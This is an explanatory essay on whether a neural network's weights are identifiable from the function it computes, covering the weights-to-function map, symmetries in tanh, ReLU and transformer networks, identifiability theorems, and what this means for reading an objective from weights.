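# Whether a neural network's weights reveal its objective when different weights compute the same function

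## Injective and surjective maps, and the map from weights to functions

A neural network turns an input into an output using a list of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Researchers would like to use the trained weights to work out things about the network, including what objective, if any, it has learned. One difficulty is that different weights can compute the same function, even in a network small enough to write on one line.

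The network has one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, a and w, and its output is a·ReLU(wx). The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. When (a, w) = (3, 2), the hidden unit doubles a positive x and the output weight triples the result, giving 6x. When (a, w) = (6, 1), the hidden unit leaves a positive x unchanged and the output weight multiplies it by six, which also gives 6x. Both settings give 0 when x is negative. They therefore compute 6·max(x, 0) at every input, so nobody could tell them apart by feeding in numbers and recording the outputs.

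A network's weights are distinct from the function it computes. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe a single unit as a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, the bias, followed by a fixed activation function such as ReLU. A network connects many such units, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. Here "weights" includes the biases; Petersen and Zech call all the adjustable numbers together "parameters". The architecture is what stays fixed while the weights vary, namely the number of units, the connections between them and the activation function they use. The function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, reserve the word "network" for the weights and call the function the network's "realisation".

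The realisation map μ takes a weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. In the example, μ(3, 2) = μ(6, 1).

### Injective, surjective, image and fibre

A map takes each element of one set, the domain, to exactly one element of another, the target. It is *injective* if it never sends two different elements to the same element, and *surjective* if it reaches every element of the target. A map with both properties is *bijective*, and only a bijective map has an inverse defined on the whole target. Doubling, as a map from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, is injective but not surjective, because nothing in the domain doubles to 1, 3 or 5. The map that sends 1 and 2 to "small" and 3 to "large" is surjective onto {small, large} but not injective.

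The *image* of a map is the set of elements it reaches. The *fibre* over an element is the set of inputs the map sends to it, so the fibre over "small" is {1, 2}.

Suppose a and w in the one-unit network can each be only 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine settings. Since w is positive, the network computes aw·max(x, 0), so the function depends only on the product aw.

| Function | Settings (a, w) in its fibre |
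|---|---|
| 1·max(x, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2·max(x, 0) | (1, 2), (2, 1) |
| 3·max(x, 0) | (1, 3), (3, 1) |
| 4·max(x, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 6·max(x, 0) | (2, 3), (3, 2) |
| 9·max(x, 0) | (3, 3) |

The map is not injective because nine settings yield only six functions, although three of those functions each come from a single setting. It is surjective onto the six functions in the table, but not onto all nine functions c·max(x, 0) with c from 1 to 9, because 5, 7 and 8 are not products of the allowed values.

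With real-number weights, the fibres become infinite. The fibre over 6·max(x, 0) is the curve of all pairs with w > 0 and aw = 6, which includes (3, 2), (6, 1) and (0.06, 100). The fibre over the zero function consists of all pairs with a = 0 or w = 0, which form two straight lines crossing at (0, 0). Starting from (0, 0), changing only a or only w leaves the function unchanged, but changing both does not.

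In larger networks, the dimension of the fibre also varies across the space of weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and seven weights. In one region of the space of weights, the graph of the function is flat, then bends upward, then bends again. Five numbers fix such a graph (the positions of two bends, two slopes and the height of the flat part), so the fibre has dimension 7 − 5 = 2. In another region, the final ReLU removes everything one hidden unit contributes. The graph is then zero up to a single bend and straight after it, so two numbers fix it and the fibre has dimension 7 − 2 = 5. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) note in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that μ is generally not injective for deep ReLU networks either.

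### Which functions a fixed architecture reaches

Every map is surjective onto its own image by definition, so asking whether μ is surjective is informative only when the target set is chosen independently of μ, for instance as the set of all continuous functions. For the one-unit network, μ is not surjective onto that set, because no choice of a and w gives f(x) = x or f(x) = |x|. Two hidden units are enough to compute either function, since x = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) and |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

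Grigsby and colleagues recall from earlier work that the realisation map is surjective onto the piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces when ReLU networks of every architecture with fixed numbers of inputs and outputs are taken together. The function x² is continuous, but no ReLU network of any size computes it exactly because it has no straight pieces.

Approximating a function is a weaker requirement than computing it exactly. The universal approximation theorems state that networks of growing size can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. For example, a ReLU network can approximate x² over an interval with many short straight segments. With the usual activation functions, the networks must be able to grow. Petersen and colleagues show that for any fixed architecture with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid, there are continuous functions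 for which the error stays above some positive amount whatever the weights. Greater depth does not always make up for narrow layers either. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) examines a theorem that ReLU networks with n inputs and layers n units wide cannot approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely, however deep they are, whereas a width of n + 1 suffices if the depth can grow.

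One exception is a network that Shen and Yang (2021) constructed in *Deep Network Approximation*. It has a fixed size (depth 11 and width 36d(2d + 1) for d inputs) and uses a special continuous activation function to approximate every continuous function on a d-dimensional cube to any accuracy. Even this network cannot represent all of these functions exactly. Another result of Petersen and colleagues shows that, with a continuous activation function, the weight settings with magnitudes no larger than a given bound yield a compact set of functions on the cube. The whole image is the union of these sets for bounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it is a countable union of compact sets. By the Baire category theorem, such a union cannot equal the space of continuous functions on the cube, because that space is infinite-dimensional.

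A failure of surjectivity limits what an architecture can learn. What an observer can infer about a network that already exists depends on injectivity.

### What a many-to-one map blocks

The weights always fix the function. Anyone who has the pair (3, 2) and knows the architecture can work out the output for any x, and the existence of the pair (6, 1) does not make the answer any less certain. (That is a point about information, not about effort. Nobody can survey the outputs of a large network on all possible inputs, even with every weight in hand.)

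The function does not determine the weights. Someone who knows the function's output at every input still knows only that the weights lie on the curve aw = 6 with w > 0. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that statisticians call such weights partially identified, meaning that one can recover from the input-output mapping at most the class of all weight settings equivalent to the true one, which is the fibre. Part of the fibre usually comes from simple, systematic changes to the weights, such as doubling a while halving w.

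Much of classical statistics assumes that this problem does not arise. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, describes two standard hypotheses: that the map from parameters to models is injective, and that an infinitesimal change in the parameters always changes the model. Well-known theorems depend on these hypotheses, including asymptotic normality, under which the plausible parameter values gather around the best one in a bell curve as data accumulate.

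Neural networks violate both assumptions. When we fit a·ReLU(wx) to noisy data from 6·max(x, 0), more data determines the product aw more precisely, but a and w can still vary along the curve where aw is constant. Singular learning theory, which Murfet works on, is a branch of Bayesian statistics that doesn't require either assumption.

### A different map: from prompts to internal states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for transformer language models of the usual text-generating kind with fixed weights, the map from a prompt to the vector of internal activations at its last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) is almost surely injective. This means that different prompts produce different vectors. The result does not contradict the discussion above, because μ is injective only if different weights produce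 different functions, which the theorem does not show.

A network's map from inputs to outputs can be injective even when the map from weights to functions is not. An example is the network a·tanh(wx), which uses tanh in place of ReLU, with weights (a, w) = (3, 2). Because tanh is strictly increasing, different inputs always give different outputs, so the map from inputs to outputs is injective at these weights. The weights (−3, −2) compute the same function because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the map from weights to functions is not injective.

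The theorem's proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. If the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that tanh has and ReLU lacks, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a weight setting that gives the two prompts different vectors. The weights therefore have probability zero of landing in that zero-volume set, both at random initialisation and after a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. The paper's phrase injectivity "with respect to the parameters" means that different prompts get different vectors for almost all weight settings, but it is easy to misread as a claim about μ.

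Their experiments agree with the theorem. Across six language models, they compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no matches among more than 343 billion pairs per model. A collision can be created deliberately by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input). Prompts that differ only in those tokens then have the same vector.

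The result also depends on the choice of domain. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers contain many non-injective operations and are invertible only on a restricted set of inputs. Prompts made of tokens from a finite vocabulary are one such set. None of this helps recover a network's weights from the function they compute.

### Policies, reward functions and the argument from redundancy

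For a system that acts, the function of interest is its *policy*. A policy is the rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation. For example, a chess network that maps a position to a probability for each legal move computes a policy. Two weight settings in the same fibre therefore give the same policy.

A *reward function* assigns a score to states, actions or transitions between states, and researchers use it as a formal stand-in for an objective. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), for example, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of state, action and time step. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, but Skalse and Abate stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that different reward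 functions can have the same optimal policy.

The simple form of the argument from redundancy is that the weights cannot reveal one objective, because many different weight settings compute the same function, and networks that compute the same function behave identically in every situation.

Two delivery robots could have different weights and still choose the same route in every possible situation. If an analyst inspected the weights and said that one robot aims to save time and the other to save fuel, no delivery would confirm the difference.

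*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contains the closest published argument to the one above. Rajcic and Søgaard start from multiple realisability, the idea that the same goal can have radically different implementations in different systems, or even several within a single system. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their premise is broader than the one above, since two systems can share a goal without producing the same output for every input.

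In the simple form of the argument, the premise is that the function does not determine the weights, which is a fact about μ. The conclusion is about a different step, from the weights to an objective. Whether the premise supports the conclusion depends on what it means for a network to have an objective, and in particular on whether the objective depends only on the network's behaviour or also on the mechanism that produces it.

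## Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

Doubling a while halving w is an example of a *parameter symmetry*, a transformation of the weights that leaves the function unchanged whatever the starting weights. A symmetry always takes a setting of the weights to another in the same fibre, so an architecture's symmetries give a minimum size for its fibres. It is harder to determine whether the fibres contain anything more, and mathematicians have answered this completely for tanh networks but only partly for ReLU networks and transformers.

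### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units, in which unit i has incoming weight wᵢ, bias bᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. With activation function σ and an output bias c, the output is

a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ) + c.

The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so swapping two units together with all their weights does not change the function. The n units can be ordered in n! ways. The same swap works in any hidden layer of a deeper network, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. It also works for any σ, provided every unit in the layer uses the same one.

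Other symmetries depend on the activation function. The sign flip that took (3, 2) to (−3, −2) in the earlier tanh example works for every tanh unit, provided the bias changes sign too, and each unit can flip independently. Three tanh units therefore have 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 patterns of sign, for 3!·2³ = 48 equivalent settings. With ten units, the count is 10!·2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion. These counts assume that no two units are identical or become identical after a flip, since some of the settings would then coincide.

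ReLU units cannot flip sign, but they can be rescaled, as in the one-unit network, because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for any positive λ. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged. Three distinct ReLU units can be ordered in six ways, and each order has a three-dimensional continuum of settings, one dimension per unit. Rescaling explains why the seven-weight network of the previous section, which has two hidden units, has a fibre of dimension 2 in the first region described there.

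*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general rule behind these cases. If applying a matrix g to the inputs of an activation function has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix to its outputs, adjusting the next layer's weights can undo the change. For tanh, g can reverse signs, and for ReLU it can rescale by positive factors. With no activation function, g can be any invertible matrix, because (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) = W₂W₁. A linear layer of h units therefore has h² dimensions of freedom, compared with h for a ReLU layer of the same size. This matters for transformers, which contain many pairs of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them.

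### Symmetries of transformers

A transformer represents each token as a vector, and its attention heads move information between tokens. A head uses three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions. The head then averages the values, weighted by those proportions, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O.

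If we write token vectors as rows, an attention head's score for positions m and n is x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, apart from a constant factor, so it depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, because M and M⁻¹ cancel in the product. Similarly, for any invertible matrix N, we can replace W_V with W_V N and W_O with N⁻¹W_O. These changes of basis give the queries, keys and values different coordinates but leave the head's output the same. Reordering the heads in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, because their outputs are added together.

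Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if two attention modules meet three mild conditions and give the same outputs on sequences of every length, their weights differ only by changes of basis and a reordering of heads. In each module, the heads must be no wider than the token vectors, the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O must have the highest rank that their sizes allow, and no two heads may have the same W_Q W_Kᵀ. The last condition is needed because two heads with the same W_Q W_Kᵀ attend to the same positions in the same proportions, so only the sum of their W_V W_O products affects the output.

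The theorem covers attention without rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use to represent each token's position. This encoding divides the coordinates of a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes x_m W_Q Θ_m Θ_nᵀ W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, where Θ_m is the rotation for position m. If we insert M and M⁻¹ as before, the rotations are between them. M and M⁻¹ then cancel for every pair of positions only if M commutes with the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference.

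Few matrices M commute with the rotations that rotary position embeddings apply to queries and keys. A matrix that mixes two planes does not, because the planes rotate at different speeds. Rotations and uniform scalings within each plane do commute. A head of size 128 has 64 planes, so *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) counts 64 remaining angles when it restricts M to rotations. Scaling the queries in each plane by some factor and the keys by its inverse adds 64 scale factors, for a total of 128 free parameters.

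| Pair of matrices in a head of size 128 | Dimensions of freedom, any invertible matrix | Dimensions of freedom, rotations only |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, no rotary encoding | 16,384 | 8,128 |
| Query and key, rotary encoding | 128 | 64 |
| Value and output | 16,384 | 8,128 |

Rotary encoding does not act on values, so it does not restrict how the value and output matrices can change without altering the function. Some models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Bento and Seabra note that all the heads in such a group must use the same change of basis for the values.

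The largest single symmetry of a transformer is rotation of the *residual stream*, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Many models normalise this vector with RMSNorm before each layer reads it, dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. The matrices that come next can absorb the gains, which leaves only the division. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so dividing and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then dividing. The function therefore stays the same if one rotates everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, and applies the reverse rotation to everything that reads from it. The rotation must be the same at every layer, because each layer adds its output to the stream. For a stream 4,096 wide, the rotations have 4,096·4,095/2 = 8,386,560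 dimensions.

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, added up such freedoms for several models. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of size 64, and a stream 768 wide. Its two changes of basis per head contribute 2·12·12·64² = 1,179,648 dimensions. GPT-2 uses an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean, so only rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed are symmetries, and these contribute 767·766/2 = 293,761. The total is 1,473,409, about 1.3% of 117 million parameters. This is a lower bound. For instance, GPT-2 adds a bias to its keys, which raises or lowers all of a query's scores by the same amount, and softmax ignores such a shift.

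For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, van Nierop's figure is 201 million dimensions, or 0.3%. This is too high because the calculation counts 16,384 query-key dimensions per head, while LLaMA's rotary encoding allows only 128. Correcting this reduces the total to roughly 118 million.

Engineers use these symmetries when they quantise a model, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits. A few unusually large values make the whole scale coarse, and a rotation can spread them over many coordinates. Bento and Seabra describe two earlier methods that do this, QuaRot, which uses randomised rotations, and SpinQuant, which learns them. They tested their own method on LLaMA-2 7B by measuring perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, on a single stretch of 2,048 tokens. Before quantisation, the perplexity was 4.08 with or without the learned rotations. After they rounded the weights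 to four bits, it was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without them. The rotated and unrotated weights compute the same function, but rounding treats each coordinate separately, so the rounded versions compute different functions.

(One of the rotations in these methods is not strictly a parameter symmetry. It acts just after an activation function, where the earlier weights cannot absorb it, so the model has to perform an extra multiplication when it runs.)

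### When the function determines the weights of a tanh network

The known symmetries give only a lower bound on the size of a fibre, because two weight settings that compute the same function might differ in some other way. If all such settings differ only by a known symmetry, the weights are *identifiable up to symmetry*, and someone who knew the whole function could in principle recover them, except for details such as the order and signs of the units.

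If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. If two tanh units have the same incoming weight and bias, the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. Any identifiability theorem has to exclude dead and duplicate units like these.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and their weights differ only by reordering and sign flips. This holds when, in both networks, every unit contributes to the output, none is constant, and no two have the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign. For such a network with three hidden units, exactly 48 settings of the weights compute the same function.

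Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, argue for this using complex numbers. For complex z, tanh(z) goes to infinity at points called poles, which lie at iπ/2 plus any whole multiple of iπ. The poles of tanh(wx + b) lie in a vertical column at −b/w, spaced π/|w| apart. Two units can cancel each other's poles completely only if their columns have the same position and spacing, which requires their incoming weights and biases to be equal up to sign. If more than two units share a column, the one with the largest |w| has the pole closest to the real axis, and only a unit with an equal |w| can cancel it. The poles of the whole function therefore reveal the units one by one.

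Charles Fefferman extended the idea to deep tanh networks in 1994, under stronger conditions. Every unit must connect to every unit in the next layer. Within a layer, the biases must be non-zero and all different. The ratio of two weights that leave the same unit must not equal any fraction of integers whose denominator is at most 100 times the square of the receiving layer's width. Under these conditions, the function determines the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to reordering and sign flips.

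Fefferman asked whether weaker conditions would suffice, and Vlačić and Bölcskei proved that they do. Their theorem covers tanh networks of any feedforward architecture, including those with missing connections or connections that skip layers. It requires only that every unit has a path to the output and that no two units with the same inputs have equal incoming weights and biases up to sign. Two such networks that compute the same function differ only in the order and signs of their units.

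This greatly limits the argument from redundancy. The 3.7 billion weight settings for ten tanh units are all the same network with its units reordered or their signs flipped. An observer with unlimited black-box access to a tanh network without surplus units could, in principle, work out its weights, except for the order and signs of the units.

Vlačić and Bölcskei start from networks that output zero for every input. A simple one is tanh(z) + tanh(−z). Adding it to another network, or replacing tanh(z) with −tanh(−z), changes the weights without changing the function. Clipped ReLU, which is ReLU with its output capped at 1, satisfies a less obvious identity, ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1). Applying it repeatedly splits one unit into two, then three, and so on without limit. The theory does not cover some zero-output networks built from ordinary ReLU, which are several layers deep and do not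 reduce to any single-layer identity.

### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases. With one hidden layer, each unit switches on at the line (or plane, in higher dimensions) where w·x + b = 0, and this produces a crease. An observer who finds the crease can work out w and b up to a common factor. Once that factor is fixed, the sharpness of the bend gives the size of the outgoing weight.

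A crease does not show on which side of it the unit is active. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, turning a unit round changes the function by a straight-line term, and the changes from several units can cancel. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give a small example, a valley with a flat bottom between 0 and 1:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.

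Both sides have two units with creases at 0 and 1. Reordering or rescaling the units can't turn one side into the other, because neither operation changes the constant added at the end, which is 0 on one side and −1 on the other.

Stock and Gribonval showed that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network's values on some bounded region determine its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, if and only if the network is irreducible and has no twins. Two hidden units are twins if the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of those of the other, so that their creases coincide. A network is irreducible if no group of its hidden units would add up to a constant if the ReLUs were removed. Violating either condition requires the weights to satisfy an exact equation, so randomly drawn weights meet both conditions with probability one. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow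 ReLU Networks*, classified the exceptional weights too, and found that all the symmetries beyond the obvious ones come from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

### Deeper ReLU networks

With more hidden layers, the creases contain more information. A second-layer unit switches on along a boundary that is straight until it crosses the crease of a first-layer unit, where it bends. The bends reveal which units come first and how strongly they connect. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this to develop an algorithm for reconstructing the network. Their main condition is that each unit's boundary intersects the boundaries of all units in adjacent layers. They also assume that the function's slope changes across every boundary, at least near these intersections. They concluded that the architecture and weights can then be recovered from the function, up to reordering and rescaling.

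In the same year, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer has some weight settings for which no other generic setting computes the same function, apart from reordered and rescaled copies. (Generic settings are those outside a negligible set of special cases.) *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for identifying a particular network's weights from its outputs on a particular set of inputs. If the condition holds, any network of the same architecture that agrees with the first on those inputs has the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, and agrees with it on all other inputs too. The three prove this by identifying the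 layers one after another.

A version of Rolnick and Kording's theorem has since turned out to need repair. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, restated it as a lemma and used it to prove that, if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of weights with positive volume has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Ramakrishnan found a network that satisfies the conditions of the lemma but not its conclusion. It has two inputs and three hidden units:

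ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

Reversing the signs inside all three ReLUs and changing −6 to −10 gives the same function, because the three expressions inside the ReLUs add up to the constant −4. This constant sum also explains the flat-bottomed valley.

The example undermines the proof of the 2023 theorem but does not refute the theorem, which requires only that some set of positive volume be free of extra symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar have since proved a more general statement by a different method. For every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, there is an open set of weights that are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling among all weight settings, not only generic ones. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so these weights are not isolated, though they need not be the majority.

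### Recovering weights in practice

The theorems above assume the function is known exactly, but an experimenter has only a finite number of outputs. Networks that compute similar functions need not have similar weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any architecture with at least three units in its first hidden layer, there is a sequence of networks whose functions approach zero while the weights needed to compute them grow without limit.

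Even so, parameters can sometimes be recovered. Stock and Gribonval mention an attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that recovers the parameters of a remote ReLU model up to floating-point precision by sending it carefully chosen inputs.

In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2024), Flavio Martinelli, Berfin Şimşek and colleagues describe a different method, which works with all the common activation functions. They treat the unknown network as a teacher and train several student networks to imitate its outputs. The students have more hidden units than the teacher, since larger networks are less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. A student that imitates the teacher well contains units that match the teacher's, plus surplus units that tend to differ from one student to the next. They therefore pool the incoming weights of all the students' units, look for clusters that many students share, and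 build a new network from those clusters.

"Expand-and-Cluster: Parameter Recovery of Neural Networks" describes a method that recovered the weights and layer sizes of trained shallow and deep networks, with less than 10% more units per layer than the original. The paper also tests the method on 150 synthetic problems to find out what makes a network easy or hard to recover. Because of the symmetries, the method can recover incoming weights only up to sign or scale, depending on the activation function. All of these networks are far smaller than a language model.

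### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

Weight changes other than reordering and rescaling can also leave a deep ReLU network's function unchanged. Grigsby and colleagues call these hidden symmetries and describe four ways they arise. Unlike the exceptions in networks with one hidden layer, hidden symmetries can persist when all the weights change slightly.

The simplest case is a unit that never switches on. Units after the first hidden layer receive only non-negative numbers, so if such a unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative, its output is always zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect. The weight between two units in neighbouring layers can also change without affecting the function if the two are never active at the same time. When the first is off, it sends zero to the second, and when the second is off, it outputs zero.

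A later layer can also remove detail that earlier layers produced, so the weights responsible for that detail no longer affect the output. Finally, the activations at a layer may all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the layer has units. The boundary of a unit in the next layer can then tilt around this subspace without changing how the unit responds to the activations that occur.

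Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common such cases are by measuring *functional dimension*, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. They evaluated the network at many random inputs, computed how each output responds to each weight, and found the rank of the resulting matrix. Rescaling removes one dimension per hidden unit, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer reaches this maximum for some setting of its weights.

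Functional dimension does not reach its maximum at every weight setting. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures, using a standard initialisation method, and counted how many had full functional dimension. In the networks below, the number of inputs equals the width of the hidden layers, and depth includes the output layer.

| Inputs and width | Full functional dimension at depth 4 | Full functional dimension at depth 6 |
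|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries become more common as depth increases, and rarer as width and the number of inputs increase together. But when the researchers kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly. They suggest that extra depth gives units more chances to be inactive, and that more inputs make the boundaries of neighbouring units more likely to cross.

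These figures come from small, untrained networks, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to later work. Functional dimension also misses some redundancy. The network for the flat-bottomed valley has the full dimension even though two of its weight settings compute the same function, because no small change leads from one setting to the other.

### Complete descriptions of fibres

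Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a full description of the fibres for one class of deep networks. The networks have two hidden layers, of which the first has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. For generic weights, it is enough to look at the signs of the weights and biases that enter the second hidden layer. The network fails to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

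- Some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off and acts as a linear unit.
- There is one first-layer unit to which every second-layer unit gives a positive weight, while all their other incoming weights and their biases are negative.

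In the third case the first-layer unit's crease does not appear in the function at all, and it can move. A version with one unit per layer shows how:

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x − ½) − ½).

Both sides equal max(x − 1, 0). The inner unit switches on at 0 on the left and at ½ on the right, but the outer unit outputs 0 until x passes 1, so this difference does not affect the final output.

From these conditions, Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculate bounds on the share of weight space that is identifiable. If both hidden layers have ten units, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. If the first has five units and the second a hundred, it is at most about 21%, because at least one of the hundred units is likely to have all its signs alike. Whether most weights are identifiable can therefore depend on the widths of the layers.

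Checking each pair of neighbouring layers is not enough to show that a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which the first two layers are identifiable together, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. Removing surplus units does not always make the weights identifiable either. For some architectures, Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of weights with a continuum of hidden symmetries even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function. This cannot happen in a tanh network, where the only obstacles to identifiability are units that one could delete or merge.

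*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses a logic in which statements can be partly true to give a complete set of symmetries for ReLU networks of any depth. These symmetries connect any two ReLU networks that compute the same function. Some of the necessary symmetries span three or more layers and involve large parts of the network, so two ReLU networks with the same function may differ in much more than the labels and scales of their units.

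In every standard architecture with interchangeable hidden units, different weights can compute the same function. Which changes to the weights preserve the function depends on the activation function and on where the network is in weight space. At generic weights, tanh networks and ReLU networks with one hidden layer have only the familiar symmetries. Deep ReLU networks have only these symmetries in some regions of weight space and additional ones in others. No comparable theorem exists for a complete transformer. The result of Tran and colleagues covers a single attention module, while a language model stacks dozens of them with other nonlinear layers in between.

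## Agreement on the tested inputs and agreement on every input

Testing a trained network reveals its outputs only on a finite set of inputs, D, whereas most of the theorems above require knowing the whole function. Two networks can agree on all of D and differ elsewhere, in which case they compute different functions and so lie in different fibres of μ.

### An example with two features

The model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has two inputs, two weights and no hidden units. Its output is w₁ at (1, 0) and w₂ at (0, 1), so no two settings of the weights compute the same function.

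Now suppose x₁ = x₂ in every input in D, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5). On these inputs the output is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, which depends only on the sum of the weights. If the correct output is x₁, all weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Let μ_D be the map from the weights to the outputs on D. Its fibre over the correct outputs is the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, which contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1000, −999). At the input (1, 0), these three settings give 1, 0 and 1000.

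A fibre of μ is the set of all weight settings that compute the same function. Networks that agree on every input also agree on the tested inputs D, so restricting μ to D either enlarges a fibre or leaves it unchanged. An enlarged fibre includes weight settings that compute different functions.

Reading the weights distinguishes weights (1, 0) from (0, 1), but testing on D cannot, even with a million more inputs where x₁ = x₂. A single test at the input (1, 0) would distinguish them, because it reveals w₁, and the known sum then gives w₂.

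Training on D cannot separate them either. The two features are always equal in D, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. Training from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and training from (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). The random starting point therefore determines the model's output on inputs whose features differ.

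*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a test of whether a finite set of inputs fixes a ReLU network's weights locally, meaning that any sufficiently close setting with the same outputs on those inputs differs only by rescaling. A set of inputs can pass only if it produces at least as many output numbers as the architecture's maximum functional dimension, so a network with one output, two hidden units and seven weights needs at least five inputs. Five may not be enough, because inputs can duplicate each other's information, as (1, 1) and (2, 2) do above. The test therefore uses the same kind of rank calculation as functional dimension, but on the given inputs. It requires access to the weights, and it does not rule out a distant setting that gives the same outputs on D.

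### Underspecified training

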